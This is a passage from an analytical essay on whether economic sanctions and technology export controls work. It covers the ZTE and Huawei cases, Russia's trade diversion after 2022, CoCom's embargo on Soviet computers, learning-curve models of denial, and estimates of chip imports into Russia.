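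Having more than one sender had no consistent effect by itself, even though multilateral efforts in the larger version of TIES won concessions in 51% of cases with a known outcome, compared with 31% for countries acting alone. Many multilateral efforts go through an institution, and the raw comparison doesn't separate the effect of the institution from the effect of having more senders. An institution can coordinate the senders and watch for members that stop cooperating, which a loose group may not be able to do.

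For seven more factors, the direction of the effect was consistent across the 842 cases, but only about half of the regressions were significant. Senders did better when they also offered rewards, when they were democracies, when the target was not a democracy, when several issues were in dispute, and when the target depended on trade with them. They did worse when the measures restricted exports to the target, as the American rules on Huawei do. The result on the target's form of government looks especially uncertain, because Nooruddin, who used other data and looked only at American sanctions, found that democratic targets were more likely to give in.

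The seventh factor is how important the disputed issue is. The article by Bapat and colleagues is hard to follow on this point. In their analysis of threats, they report that threats work better when the issue is salient, a label that covers security, territory and human rights among other things, but they conclude that senders do better when issues are less salient. Morgan and Kobayashi's later study supports that conclusion, because it found that threats over military action, territory or arms supplies succeeded less often than other threats. This also fits the simple inequality, since a target will usually put a higher V on such matters.

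Running every combination of factors guards against results that depend on which regression was chosen, but it doesn't show that the two surviving factors cause success. Senders may go to an international institution mainly when a target is already isolated, and the isolation could then explain the success. Still, the finding on damage recurs in study after study.

### Why rivals concede less

The simple inequality leaves out future disputes, which Drezner argues governments also consider. A target that expects more disputes with the sender will worry that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, either by giving the sender something useful or by making the target look easy to pressure. If F is the future loss the target expects from conceding, it concedes only when p × D > V + F. F is small between friends but can be larger than V between rivals.

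The same expectation makes senders more willing to use sanctions against rivals, even at a high cost to themselves. Governments are therefore keenest to coerce the countries that will concede least, which is the paradox in the title of Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998). An ally concedes a lot if sanctions would hurt it far more than they would hurt the sender, and without such a gap the sender doesn't try. A rival makes moderate concessions when the gap is large and minor ones when it is small. Drezner's account covers both Israel, which gave way over the loan guarantees, and Iraq, which held on to Kuwait under far heavier sanctions.

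Drezner's own statistical tests strongly supported his theory, but later studies have given it less support. In Nooruddin's corrected estimates, countries in a military dispute with the United States were much less likely to give in, as Drezner would predict, but so were formal allies, the opposite of what he would predict. Bapat and colleagues found no consistent effect for either alliances or long-standing rivalries at any stage. The fear of future weakness may be real but vary too much for a list of alliances and rivalries to capture. It is a plausible but unproven reason to expect little from coercion between the United States and China.

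### When giving in no longer brings relief

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested the reasoning inside the bargaining model, and none of the six predictions they tested received solid support. In the model, threats should work more often when the sender cares a lot about the issue, because a vulnerable target is then less likely to bluff. In the data, they worked less often. The model also implies that senders should be less likely to impose sanctions on a target that holds out even though sanctions would hurt it badly, because holding out makes it look tough. Senders were, if anything, more likely to sanction such targets. Morgan, who helped write the original model, concludes that its mechanism is wrong.

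Their explanation starts from the fact that governments don't do most of the trading. A sender passes a law, and firms on both sides obey it, evade it or find other business. If a ban stops trade worth $3 million a year, the target pays the cost of adjusting, most of it early on, rather than losing $3 million every year until the ban ends. Once the target has adjusted, the ban may hardly matter. Lifting it may not bring the old business back, because the firms have signed other contracts or closed.

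Suppose that, in the invented example, all of the damage to a vulnerable target comes at the start, so even a short spell of sanctions does the full 20 of damage instead of 5. Once sanctions hit, giving in leaves the target at −20, while standing firm leaves it at −10 because it keeps a policy worth 10. It would rather have conceded to the threat, but now it has no reason to concede. A sender in this position is therefore unlikely to succeed unless it does so early. Morgan and Kobayashi note that when imposed sanctions do work, they tend to work within months, but they offer this explanation as speculation and have not tested it.

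If they are right, enforcement matters more, because a ban that firms can ignore imposes no adjustment costs. Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon (2015) built a model with firms as players alongside the two governments to study how the sender's share of the target's market affects enforcement. A sender that strictly enforces a ban takes sales away from its own companies, and foreign competitors may keep those customers for good. If the target can easily replace the sender's firms, the sender hurts them for little gain and may prefer not to enforce the ban. A target that expects this will take the threat less seriously. The sender has less reason to relax enforcement when no competitor can supply the same goods, as with a chokepoint in the chip supply chain.

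### ZTE in 2018

The case of ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival in telecom equipment, shows coercion under mostly favorable conditions. In March 2017 the company admitted that it had shipped American technology to Iran in violation of US sanctions. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion and a seven-year ban on buying American goods. The Commerce Department suspended the ban on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement, which made the ban a threat in the model's sense.

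It did not work. ZTE told the department that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid most of them their full bonuses. In April 2018 the department put the ban into force. ZTE depended on American suppliers for essential parts, including Qualcomm's phone chips, and could not quickly replace them. On 9 May it announced that its main operations had stopped.

The Commerce Department had imposed the ban as a punishment, without saying how ZTE could get it lifted. But on 13 May, President Trump said he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. ZTE and the department settled in early June. ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, more than its profit for the whole of 2017, and to place another $400 million in escrow. It also agreed to replace its board and senior management and to accept monitors chosen by the department for ten years. The department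 lifted the ban on 13 July, less than three months after imposing it.

In the model's terms, ZTE was a vulnerable target that had bluffed. The damage from the ban threatened the company's existence, but it could meet the demand and keep its business intact. ZTE also had good reason to expect relief, because the settlement tied the end of the ban to the payments. It settled before it could adapt to doing without American parts.

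It is less clear that pressure alone produced this outcome. Washington was negotiating with Beijing over trade at the time, and Trump presented the rescue partly as a favour to Xi, so the sender changed its position as well as the target. In TIES, the outcome would probably count as either a negotiated settlement or a concession, and that classification would determine whether it was a success under the stricter definition. The case does show how much it matters that a target can end the penalty by conceding something. For four weeks ZTE suffered enormous damage and had no such concession to offer.

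### Which of these conditions Huawei met

When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Huawei resembled ZTE in its business and legal troubles but much less in the conditions that matter for coercion. Both companies sold telecom equipment and phones and relied on American technology, and American prosecutors had accused both of breaking the sanctions on Iran.

| Condition | ZTE in 2018 | Huawei from 2019 |
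|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | Yes, main operations stopped within weeks | Yes to some of its businesses, but the company kept operating |
| Limited demand | Yes, a fine, new managers and monitors | No published demand |
| Relief in return for conceding | Yes, after payment | No stated route off the list |
| Backing from an international institution | No | No |
| Little fear of future conflict | No | No |

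The most important condition here is that a concession brings relief. Trump suggested in May 2019 that a trade deal with China might include Huawei, which would have made the restrictions negotiable. But the agreement signed in January 2020 left them in place. In September 2021 Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, settled her case with American prosecutors and returned to China, but the company stayed on the list. A reasonable executive at Huawei would have put s, the chance that the restrictions continue after a concession, close to 1. With p also close to 1, Huawei would gain almost nothing by conceding, however large D is.

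So the evidence on coercion gives little reason to expect a concession from Huawei, and we can learn little about whether the restrictions worked from the absence of one. TIES would exclude the restrictions if they came with no demand. Its targets are also countries, whereas Huawei is a company that Washington can pressure while Beijing supports it.

Threats also lose their advantage when the aim is denial. A sender that wants a concession should give clear warning, because a target that yields early saves both sides the cost of sanctions. But warning a rival before cutting off a technology gives it time to stockpile parts and look for other suppliers, so the sender has good reason to give no warning. The ban on ZTE, 13 months before Huawei's listing, showed every large Chinese technology company what losing American suppliers would mean.

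## How sanctioned countries absorb the damage

Heavy economic damage is one of the few factors that studies of coercion consistently link to success. But a trade ban hurts exporters and importers first, and a ruler feels only the damage that remains after traders have found new partners, firms have adjusted and the government has decided who should bear the loss.

### Selling to someone else

In 2021 China and India together bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by the first quarter of 2023 the two countries were buying close to 75%, according to figures that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. Europe, previously the largest buyer, took very little. This shift to other buyers, which economists call trade diversion, can greatly reduce what a ban costs the target. For example, if Russia used to sell a barrel in Europe for $80 and now sells it in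 India for $65, with $5 in extra shipping costs, it loses $20 a barrel instead of the $80 it would lose with no other buyer.

Economic Research Forum's *Effectiveness of export sanctions* (2017) reports that after sanctions in March 2008, Iranian exporters also redirected goods to countries that had not joined the sanctions, but ended up worse off. The sanctions therefore hurt Iran's exporters more than they reduced its total exports.

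Yalcin and colleagues measured how the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 changed Russia's trade. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their economic size and from factors such as distance that make trade easier or harder. Their version adjusts for lasting features of each pair of countries. It also adjusts for anything that affects all of a country's exports or all of its imports in a given year, so a boom in India does not count as a change in India's relations with Russia. They could then estimate whether Russia traded more or less with each partner than the model would predict.

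By this measure, the recent sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. Complete trade bans in the same data reduced trade by 64% on average. Within the European Union, the effect on trade with Russia was strongest for Sweden, Czechia and Poland, while Malta's trade with Russia rose relative to the comparison group.

A gravity estimate of a relative fall in trade can show that sanctions redirected trade without showing how much trade Russia lost. Suppose Russia sold goods worth 100 to Germany and 100 to Brazil before the sanctions. If it then sells 60 to Germany and 80 to Brazil, sales to Germany have fallen by 25% relative to sales to Brazil, and total sales have fallen from 200 to 140. If it sells 90 and 120 instead, the relative fall is the same, but total sales have risen to 210.

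Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary diversion would explain. Taken literally, the estimates imply increases of about 40% for China, 141% for India and 23% for Turkey, relative to the comparison group. Yalcin and colleagues warn against relying on the exact figures, but they infer that trading with Russia became cheaper or easier for these three countries. They suggest this change could offset Russia's losses from Western sanctions or even leave it better off.

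That last possibility needs stronger evidence than relative trade flows. Yalcin and colleagues did not calculate Russia's total gain or loss, and Russia was already free to sell more to India before 2022. More recent figures also show that diversion has limits. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, puts Russia's oil and gas revenue at $102 billion from January to November 2025, down 22% from 2024. It attributes the fall partly to sanctions, but also to low world prices, a stronger rouble and Ukrainian drone strikes. New American and British sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil left millions of barrels at sea without buyers.

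### Countries that help the target

Sanctions create business opportunities for countries that don't take part. The political scientist Bryan Early studied nearly a hundred American sanctions cases between 1950 and 2002, looking for countries that sharply increased their trade with the target. A single such country made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year, according to his summary in Cato Unbound, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014). If sanctions would otherwise have a 5% chance of success each year, that reduction would lower it to 3.5%, and the chance of success over ten years would fall from about 40% to about 30%.

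Iran relied for decades on trade with the United Arab Emirates, and Cuba traded with Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France. Most of these countries are close American allies. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early's study of 77 cases from 1950 to 1990, found that a sender's close allies were more likely than other countries to undercut its sanctions through trade. Senders may be reluctant to punish their allies, which would make this trade safer as well as profitable.

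Other governments help for political reasons and may lose money doing so. The Soviet Union gave Cuba large aid packages, as did Venezuela after Hugo Chávez came to power. Early found that when foreign aid to a target rose by about $230 million in a year, sanctions were 9% less likely to succeed that year and 41% more likely to end in failure. Relying on aid also makes a target vulnerable, because a similar cut made sanctions 9% more likely to succeed.

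A sender can respond by building a wider coalition. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that sanctions by several countries do significantly more economic damage than sanctions by one. If other countries won't join, the sender can use secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for dealing with the target. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in American penalties for illegally processing payments for countries under American sanctions.

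Sanctions can also reduce a target's trade with countries outside the dispute, which can matter even when the effect on each trading partner is small. Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov estimated this effect in *The Extraterritorial Effects of Sanctions* (2022). According to their summary for CEPR, a London research network, the average sanction acted like a 7.55% tariff on trade between the sanctioning country and the target, and like a 1.33% tariff on the target's trade with everyone else.

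If the sender accounts for 30% of the target's trade, the direct barrier adds about 2.3% to the cost of the target's total trade and the indirect barrier adds about 0.9%. If the sender accounts for only 10%, they add about 0.8% and 1.2%, respectively. This rough calculation ignores how trade would adjust, but it shows why a sender that trades little with the target may do most of its damage through other countries.

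The American embargo on Cuba is the main test of how much pressure on third countries adds to the damage from sanctions. The 2022 version of the study estimated that the embargo alone reduced Cuba's economic welfare by 1.27%, and that the loss rose to 1.84% once pressure on other countries was included. Less than a third of the loss was therefore indirect. *Identifying and quantifying the extraterritorial effects of sanctions* (2024), the later version, found that most countries outside the embargo traded less with Cuba, while its allies and neighbours traded more. Both versions find an indirect loss, but according to Felbermayr and colleagues, the later one puts it well above the direct loss.

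Economists also disagree about how much of Cuba's poverty the embargo explains. Bastos, Geloso and Bologna Pavlik estimate how much higher Cuba's income would be without socialist economic policies, and attribute less than a tenth of that gap to the embargo. In *Identifying the effect of the US embargo on the Cuban economy*, Rodríguez (2026) objects that they assume too weak a link between trade and income. He also disputes how they divide the blame when the embargo and other causes make each other worse.

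Suppose, for example, that an embargo alone would reduce a country's income from 100 to 90, bad policies alone would reduce it to 50, and the two together reduce it to 35. The total loss is 65, but the separate losses add up to only 60. Assigning the extra 5 to the policies makes the embargo responsible for 15% of the loss, while assigning it to the embargo raises that share to 23%, and the data alone can't show which is right.

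Secondary sanctions also cause conflict with the countries whose help the sender needs. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the European Union responded to an American law on Cuba in 1996 by prohibiting Europeans from complying with certain American sanctions and allowing European companies to recover damages. A European firm can therefore face penalties in America for trading with Cuba and legal trouble at home if it refuses to trade.

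More recently, President Trump imposed a 50% tariff on Indian goods in response to India's purchases of Russian oil. Sibley argues in *Six Steps to Sanction Russia's War Economy* that the tariff angered India without punishing Russia directly, and recommends sanctions on the refineries that buy the oil and on their financial backers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank that favours strong economic pressure, also calls for more aggressive secondary sanctions. Narrower penalties would probably disrupt less unrelated trade, but Washington would still have to confront countries it wants as partners.

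### Adjusting at home

Targets also change what they produce. When sanctions make imported food expensive, local farmers can sell more of their own. *On the Heterogeneous Effects of Sanctions on Trade and Welfare* (Felbermayr, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2020) estimates that trade sanctions raised production in some Iranian farm sectors by up to 30%. This figure comes from a model that simulated Iran's economy without sanctions, not from an observed rise in harvests.

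Even if the model is right, higher farm output doesn't mean Iran benefited. Farmers needed land, workers and water that Iran could have used for something else, and consumers may have paid more for food. But the adjustment made Iran less dependent on imports in those sectors, and sanctioned countries generally get better at adjusting over time.

A government can also protect the firms it cares about most with state contracts, loan guarantees, new capital or tax breaks. Ahn and Ludema (2019), in *The sword and the shield*, studied this in Russia after the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions over Ukraine in 2014. Those sanctions targeted particular people and companies, so the economists could compare sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones.

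Ahn's 2022 presentation *The Sword and the Shield* describes a sample of 80,902 companies, including 545 under sanctions and 2,392 of their subsidiaries. Comparing firms in the same industry and country removed the effect of the fall in oil prices, which hit Russia at about the same time as the sanctions. On average, sanctioned firms lost a quarter of their revenue, half the value of their assets and a third of their employees relative to the others.

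For firms on official Russian lists of strategically important companies, the estimated effect of the sanctions on revenue and survival disappeared, and the effect on assets and employment was only about half as large. An observer who looked only at these firms could conclude that the sanctions had failed.

Ahn replies that the government had to pay for this protection. He estimates that sanctioned firms lost about $95 billion, or 4.2% of Russia's economy in 2013, and that strategic firms would have lost another $77 billion without protection. He counts the $77 billion as a cost to the government, which brings the total to $173 billion after rounding, or 7.5% of the economy.

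The $77 billion is inferred from how strategic firms performed, not taken from records of what Russia spent. Only 40 of the companies in the original lists were both strategic and under sanctions, and some may have done well for other reasons, such as rising military orders. But whatever the true amount, a state that spends money to rescue an arms company has less to spend on other things, even though the company's accounts look healthy.

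Ahn also found much greater damage in industries that relied on Western services such as finance and technology. Firms could apparently replace many Western goods, but not these services. He warns that sanctions encourage other countries to develop alternatives, which may gradually weaken the West's advantage in services.

### From the economy to the ruler

The costs that remain don't necessarily fall on the people who make decisions. *Sanctions and Household Welfare*, by Haidar and Karimi, uses Iranian household data to study the 2012 sanctions that cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the international payment messaging system. As a share of their earlier spending, poorer households lost 2.3 to 2.8 times as much as wealthier ones. Ahn notes that authoritarian governments can deliberately shift harm from favoured firms to the general public, which makes a targeted sanction resemble a broad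 one.

Iraq is the clearest example of sanctions that did severe damage without achieving their political aim. The United Nations imposed them on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait, and all of Iraq's major trading partners cooperated. According to Drezner, Iraq lost half its national product, far more damage than any other sanctions of the century caused, but the sanctions did not get Iraq out of Kuwait.

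The Security Council extended the sanctions in April 1991 and demanded that Iraq reveal its weapons programmes, recognise the border with Kuwait and pay reparations. In 1999, Drezner judged that Saddam Hussein had given way only when he also faced military threats, and that sanctions had, if anything, strengthened his rule. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the combination of sanctions, inspections and military pressure may have restrained Iraq more than its public defiance suggested. Saddam nevertheless stayed in power under sanctions for more than twelve years.

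Economic hardship can even help a ruler. When goods are scarce, people depend more on whoever distributes them, and the government can reward its supporters first. It can also blame foreigners for the shortages and rally people behind it. This support is hard to measure in a dictatorship because people who don't protest may be loyal or afraid.

*Dealing with Tyranny*, by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, compares how different dictatorships responded to sanctions between 1960 and 1997. Sanctions made rulers whose power was mainly personal more likely to lose office, including through coups, but had little effect on leaders of military or dominant-party regimes. Those regimes collected more tax and spent more on buying support and on repression.

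Licht (2015) found that sanctions have a much smaller effect on leaders in general than earlier studies had reported, and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. A simple comparison of leaders who face sanctions with those who don't can overstate the effect, because senders may choose targets whose leaders are already in trouble. If such leaders have a 20% chance of losing office in a year and others have a 10% chance, sanctions could appear to double the risk even if they had no effect. Licht allowed for differences of this kind and used better data on how leaders lose power.

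Sanctioned countries can replace some of their lost trade, which may help explain why researchers disagree about whether costlier sanctions work better. Felbermayr and colleagues find it puzzling that higher costs don't necessarily make sanctions more successful, while *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* calls the link between cost and success one of the strongest findings in the field. If researchers count the trade a target loses with the sender but not the trade it gains elsewhere, they will overestimate the damage, and the target's refusal to yield will seem puzzling.

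### What civilians pay

The most prominent recent estimate of civilian deaths from sanctions comes from Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*. They compared death rates across countries and over time, using several methods meant to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes. They attributed about 564,000 deaths a year (range 368,000 to 761,000) to unilateral sanctions, which are imposed without United Nations backing. Mortality rose by about 9% among children under five and about 2% among people aged 60 to 80. They found no statistical evidence that United Nations sanctions affected mortality.

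*Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025), a letter to the same journal, calls this evidence compelling. The study's findings deserve serious attention, but its total is much less certain than a count of recorded deaths. Governments often impose sanctions on countries that already suffer from war, repression or economic collapse, which also kill people. The range reflects statistical uncertainty but not the possibility that the methods fail to separate the effects of these problems from those of sanctions.

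The estimates also come from a source with a strong position on the policy. *New study estimates over half a million people die each year*, a press release from CEPR (the Washington institute, not the London network with the same initials), includes a statement calling such sanctions "immoral and indefensible". In its analysis of Cuba, the institute says tightened American sanctions, including a fuel blockade, are very likely the main cause of the country's economic and humanitarian crisis. This position doesn't make the estimates wrong, but it is a good reason for other researchers to repeat them.

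Such estimates were badly wrong in Iraq. In the 1990s many people believed that sanctions had caused an enormous rise in child deaths, and Drezner reported a sevenfold increase in infant mortality, but surveys after 2003 found no major rise. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the earlier data. The newer study covers many countries, and the Iraqi case doesn't refute it, but a sanctioned government has an interest in exaggerating civilian deaths.

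Even a much lower death toll would be a serious objection to sanctions. The deaths would also do little to help the sender if the ruler doesn't depend on the people who are suffering.

### Costs as a warning to others

When Russia invaded Ukraine, almost all scholars expected sanctions to hurt its economy without making it withdraw. Felbermayr and colleagues report that most still supported severe sanctions, partly because the damage might deter Russia from attacking again or other governments from launching attacks of their own.

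An American official said in a speech at the think tank Brookings (2024) that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the sanctions were also meant to raise the immediate cost of the war and weaken Russia's ability to project power. The United States and its partners had earlier threatened their most severe sanctions to deter the invasion, without success.

The sanctions on Russia may still deter other governments from aggression, though no database would record that. The warning would be stronger if Russia's losses looked large and lasting. If Russia appears to recover by finding new customers and protecting its key firms, other governments may conclude that they could do the same.

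## How denying a technology is supposed to slow a rival

Coercion fails if the target accepts the damage and carries on, but denial can still succeed, because a factory without the right machines can't make advanced chips, however determined its government is. The success rates for coercion don't show how often denial works, because they measure political concessions, which denial measures aren't meant to win. The few cases of impaired military potential in the Hufbauer list don't show it either, since most of the successes also involved force or covert action.

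### Delay, quantity and cost

The most natural measure of denial is delay, the extra time a target needs to reach a level it would otherwise have reached sooner:

delay = date reached with the restriction − date reached without it

The delay a restriction causes is different from the lead held by the country imposing it. Suppose American firms make a certain chip in 2021, and a rival makes it in 2028 but would have made it in 2025 without the restriction. The Americans lead by seven years, but the restriction caused only three of them. Officials usually quote the lead, which is much easier to observe.

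A target can also reach a technical level on time but benefit little from it. A laboratory that produces ten working chips has shown that its engineers can make them, but an AI developer needs thousands. Two other measures account for this. The quantity forgone is the number of chips the target would have obtained without the restriction, minus the number it gets. The extra cost is how much more it pays for each chip. A country that would have bought 2,000 chips a year at $15,000 each, but now gets 1,000 at $30,000 each, forgoes 1,000 chips a year and pays $15,000 extra for each one it gets.

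### What a chokepoint needs

Withholding a product achieves little if the target can buy it from someone else. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why users of some economic networks have no alternative. Newcomers tend to join the part of a network that already has the most connections, so business becomes concentrated in a few hubs. The bank messaging system SWIFT grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A government with legal authority over such a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It may also be able to monitor the traffic through the hub.

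To shut other countries out of a hub, a government needs the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners act. The United States could collect a great deal of foreign internet traffic because so much of it crossed American networks, but it lacked the institutions to make its internet companies shut other countries out. The oil market has many sellers and no hub, so no government can control it from a single point.

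For a technology, this account and the record of earlier export controls suggest four conditions:

- Few firms can supply the item.
- The governments that host those firms agree to withhold it.
- The target needs years to make or find a substitute.
- The sender can detect leaks before they grow large.

EUV lithography machines clearly meet the first condition, but their only maker, ASML, is Dutch, so Washington needs the Netherlands to cooperate. Agreement is harder to keep when several countries host suppliers, because each gives up sales, and if one country starts selling again, the others have lost customers without keeping the technology from the rival.

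Replacing a foreign technology is different from replacing SWIFT. Banks use SWIFT because other banks do, so anyone building a rival system would have to persuade thousands of them to switch. A toolmaker's position depends mostly on know-how, which a determined country can try to acquire, and Farrell and Newman expect targets to do so. They report that the American ban on ZTE in 2018 seems to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers and whether it needed its own factories.

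Leaks are also easier to spot in a messaging system than in the chip trade, because the system's hub records every transaction, while chips can be resold without any such record. Large machines are easier to track than chips because their makers sell few of them and often service them for years.

### How a ban can help the target's own suppliers

A ban on imports does much the same for home suppliers as a very high tariff. It removes their foreign competitors and leaves them with the customers. This matters because manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. Aircraft makers noticed in the 1930s that their costs fell by a roughly constant percentage each time their total output doubled. Economists call this relationship the learning curve and write the cost of the nth unit as

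C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), with b = −log₂(1 − r)

where r is the learning rate, the share by which cost falls with each doubling. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

Imagine a country whose buyers spend $30 million a year on AI chips. Imported chips cost $15,000 each, so they get 2,000 a year. A domestic firm has made 1,000 chips so far and can make more for $30,000 each, but nobody buys them at that price. Then foreign governments ban chip exports to the country, and its buyers spend the same $30 million on domestic chips, which the firm sells at cost. The firm's learning rate is 20%, meaning that its cost per chip falls by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles. Buyers in the sender's country, one of those imposing the ban, get 4,000 chips a year throughout.

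| Time | Price the target pays per chip | Target's chips per year | Gap with the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | $15,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Start of the ban | $30,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| After 2 years | $20,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| After 5 years | $14,900 | 2,020 | 1,980 |
| After 10 years | $11,300 | 2,650 | 1,350 |

The ban widens the gap by half at first, but after about five years the gap is smaller than it was before. The target needs more than ten years to make up for all the chips it missed. A project that takes 10,000 chips would therefore finish after six years instead of five, but one that takes 30,000 would finish more than a year earlier than without the ban.

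Small changes to the assumptions overturn this result. The example holds the price of foreign chips constant, but real chipmakers keep improving. If foreign chips became just 5% cheaper every year, the home firm would never match their price. It would come closest after eight years, when its chips would still cost 25% more, and then the gap would widen again. If foreign prices stayed constant but the learning rate were 10% instead of 20%, the firm would need 55 years to catch up rather than five. A country with a tenth of the budget would need almost 50 years, because its firm would get much less practice.

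The example also assumes that the home firm would have sold nothing without the ban. If the government was already subsidising domestic chips or telling state companies to buy them, the firm would have gained much of that practice anyway, so the ban adds less.

Most important for the chip restrictions, the firm has to be able to keep improving. If the sender also withholds manufacturing tools, and the firm can't get its costs below $20,000 without them, the target is stuck at 1,500 chips a year, 500 fewer than it used to import, until someone replaces the tools. Banning only finished chips gives home firms a market without stopping them from learning, which is a reason to also restrict the tools that Huawei's manufacturers need. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a similar idea from the Cold War, when a Pentagon task force argued in 1976 for controlling the know-how to design and manufacture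 products rather than focusing on the products themselves.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

The longest test of denial is the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated through CoCom from 1949 to 1994. The embargo restricted goods including computers, software, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery. In *Economic Containment*, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno examines how the members cooperated without a treaty, under what they called a gentlemen's agreement.

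Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list of militarily significant goods. In the 1970s relations with Moscow improved, and members asked for exceptions thousands of times a year. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that were sold in countless shops, so the embargo covered goods that were far from being chokepoints. Agreement was also fragile. Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviets its milling machines, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

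A great deal of Western technology got past CoCom's controls. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is even weaker. Its 42 participating countries include Russia, and each decides for itself what to license.

Most estimates of what CoCom achieved are in years of technological lead. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since Mountain's lead of two to five years is for the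 same decade as the department's 10–12. Both came from officials whose job was to restrict technology, and neither separates the delay CoCom caused from the lead the United States would have had anyway.

That separation is hard to make in computing. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of relying on their own designs. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The embargo made it harder to buy the originals and the tools to make them, but a country that copies finished products will be years behind even without an embargo. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller, who makes the same point about Soviet chips.

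Soviet organisations also made poor use of the technology they had. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* recounts that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and that many stood idle years later. A 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand. In 1969, the CIA concluded that the Soviet system itself delayed the introduction of foreign equipment and made it less effective.

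The simple version of the learning-curve argument overlooks that a protected home market helps a firm learn only if the firm has some reason to learn. Soviet computer makers had a largely protected home market for four decades and did not catch up. Planners rewarded managers for meeting quotas, and trying out a new process put the quota at risk.

Lind and Mastanduno think Chinese firms are far better at absorbing foreign technology because they face international competition. They point out that China accounts for 80% of the world's solar cell exports and supplies 80% of its lithium-ion batteries. But China's solar industry drew on Australian researchers and Californian investors, so its rise shows more about what Chinese firms can do with foreign help than without it.

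Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. That is probably right for the civilian economy, but for the military it fits less well with the Defense Department's figures. If foreign technology did cut the American lead in microelectronics by about half, Soviet engineers must have been able to use a good deal of it, and they would presumably have had more of it sooner without the controls.

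*Cold War Computer Arms Race* makes the stronger case that the computer embargo put the Soviets at a disadvantage that Washington could exploit. AFSA treats Moscow's hard lobbying against the controls as perhaps the best indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying suggests that Soviet leaders wanted the controls lifted, but it doesn't show how many years the controls set them back. Philip Hanson's careful study of Soviet technology imports concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

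### Chips for Russian weapons since 2022

Much better statistics are available for the export controls on Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several partners restricted goods that Russia's arms industry needs. Chips are the top priority on their common list of 50 types of goods because they are essential to precision-guided weapons and Russia cannot make them itself.

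*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, shows that Russia's imports of the listed goods fell to well under half their pre-invasion average, then partly recovered because of Chinese suppliers. Direct sales from the countries imposing the controls nearly stopped, while China's share of the total rose from 25–30% to about 75%.

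Chips were especially hard to replace. Russia had bought most of them from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. In December 2021 purchases jumped to $63 million, apparently because Russia was stockpiling before the invasion. Hong Kong then became the largest supplier, but its sales hardly made up for the lost Dutch ones, and some of the chips it sold were probably Western. Russia found new sellers for bearings, optical components and similar parts, which many more countries can supply, and its imports of these probably fell very little. One would expect this pattern if the number of suppliers matters.

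An earlier count by KSE Institute (2024) found a much smaller fall. It put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Much of the difference may come from the data. Complete Russian customs records are not available for the period after 2023, so the newer work relies on what Russia's trading partners report. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that these reports miss a meaningful part of the trade, so the real fall is probably smaller than the one they measured.

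The comparison with pre-war imports has the opposite flaw. It understates the effect of the controls, because Russia needs far more of these goods in wartime. If imports would have risen from 100 to 150 without the controls but fell to 60 instead, the controls reduced them by 90, while the comparison shows a drop of only 40.

Pressure on intermediaries could work quickly. In 2023, Russia's monthly imports from India of one group of listed goods, mainly electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras, never exceeded about $10 million. They reached $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September, after the US Treasury reportedly hinted to Indian banks that they risked secondary sanctions.

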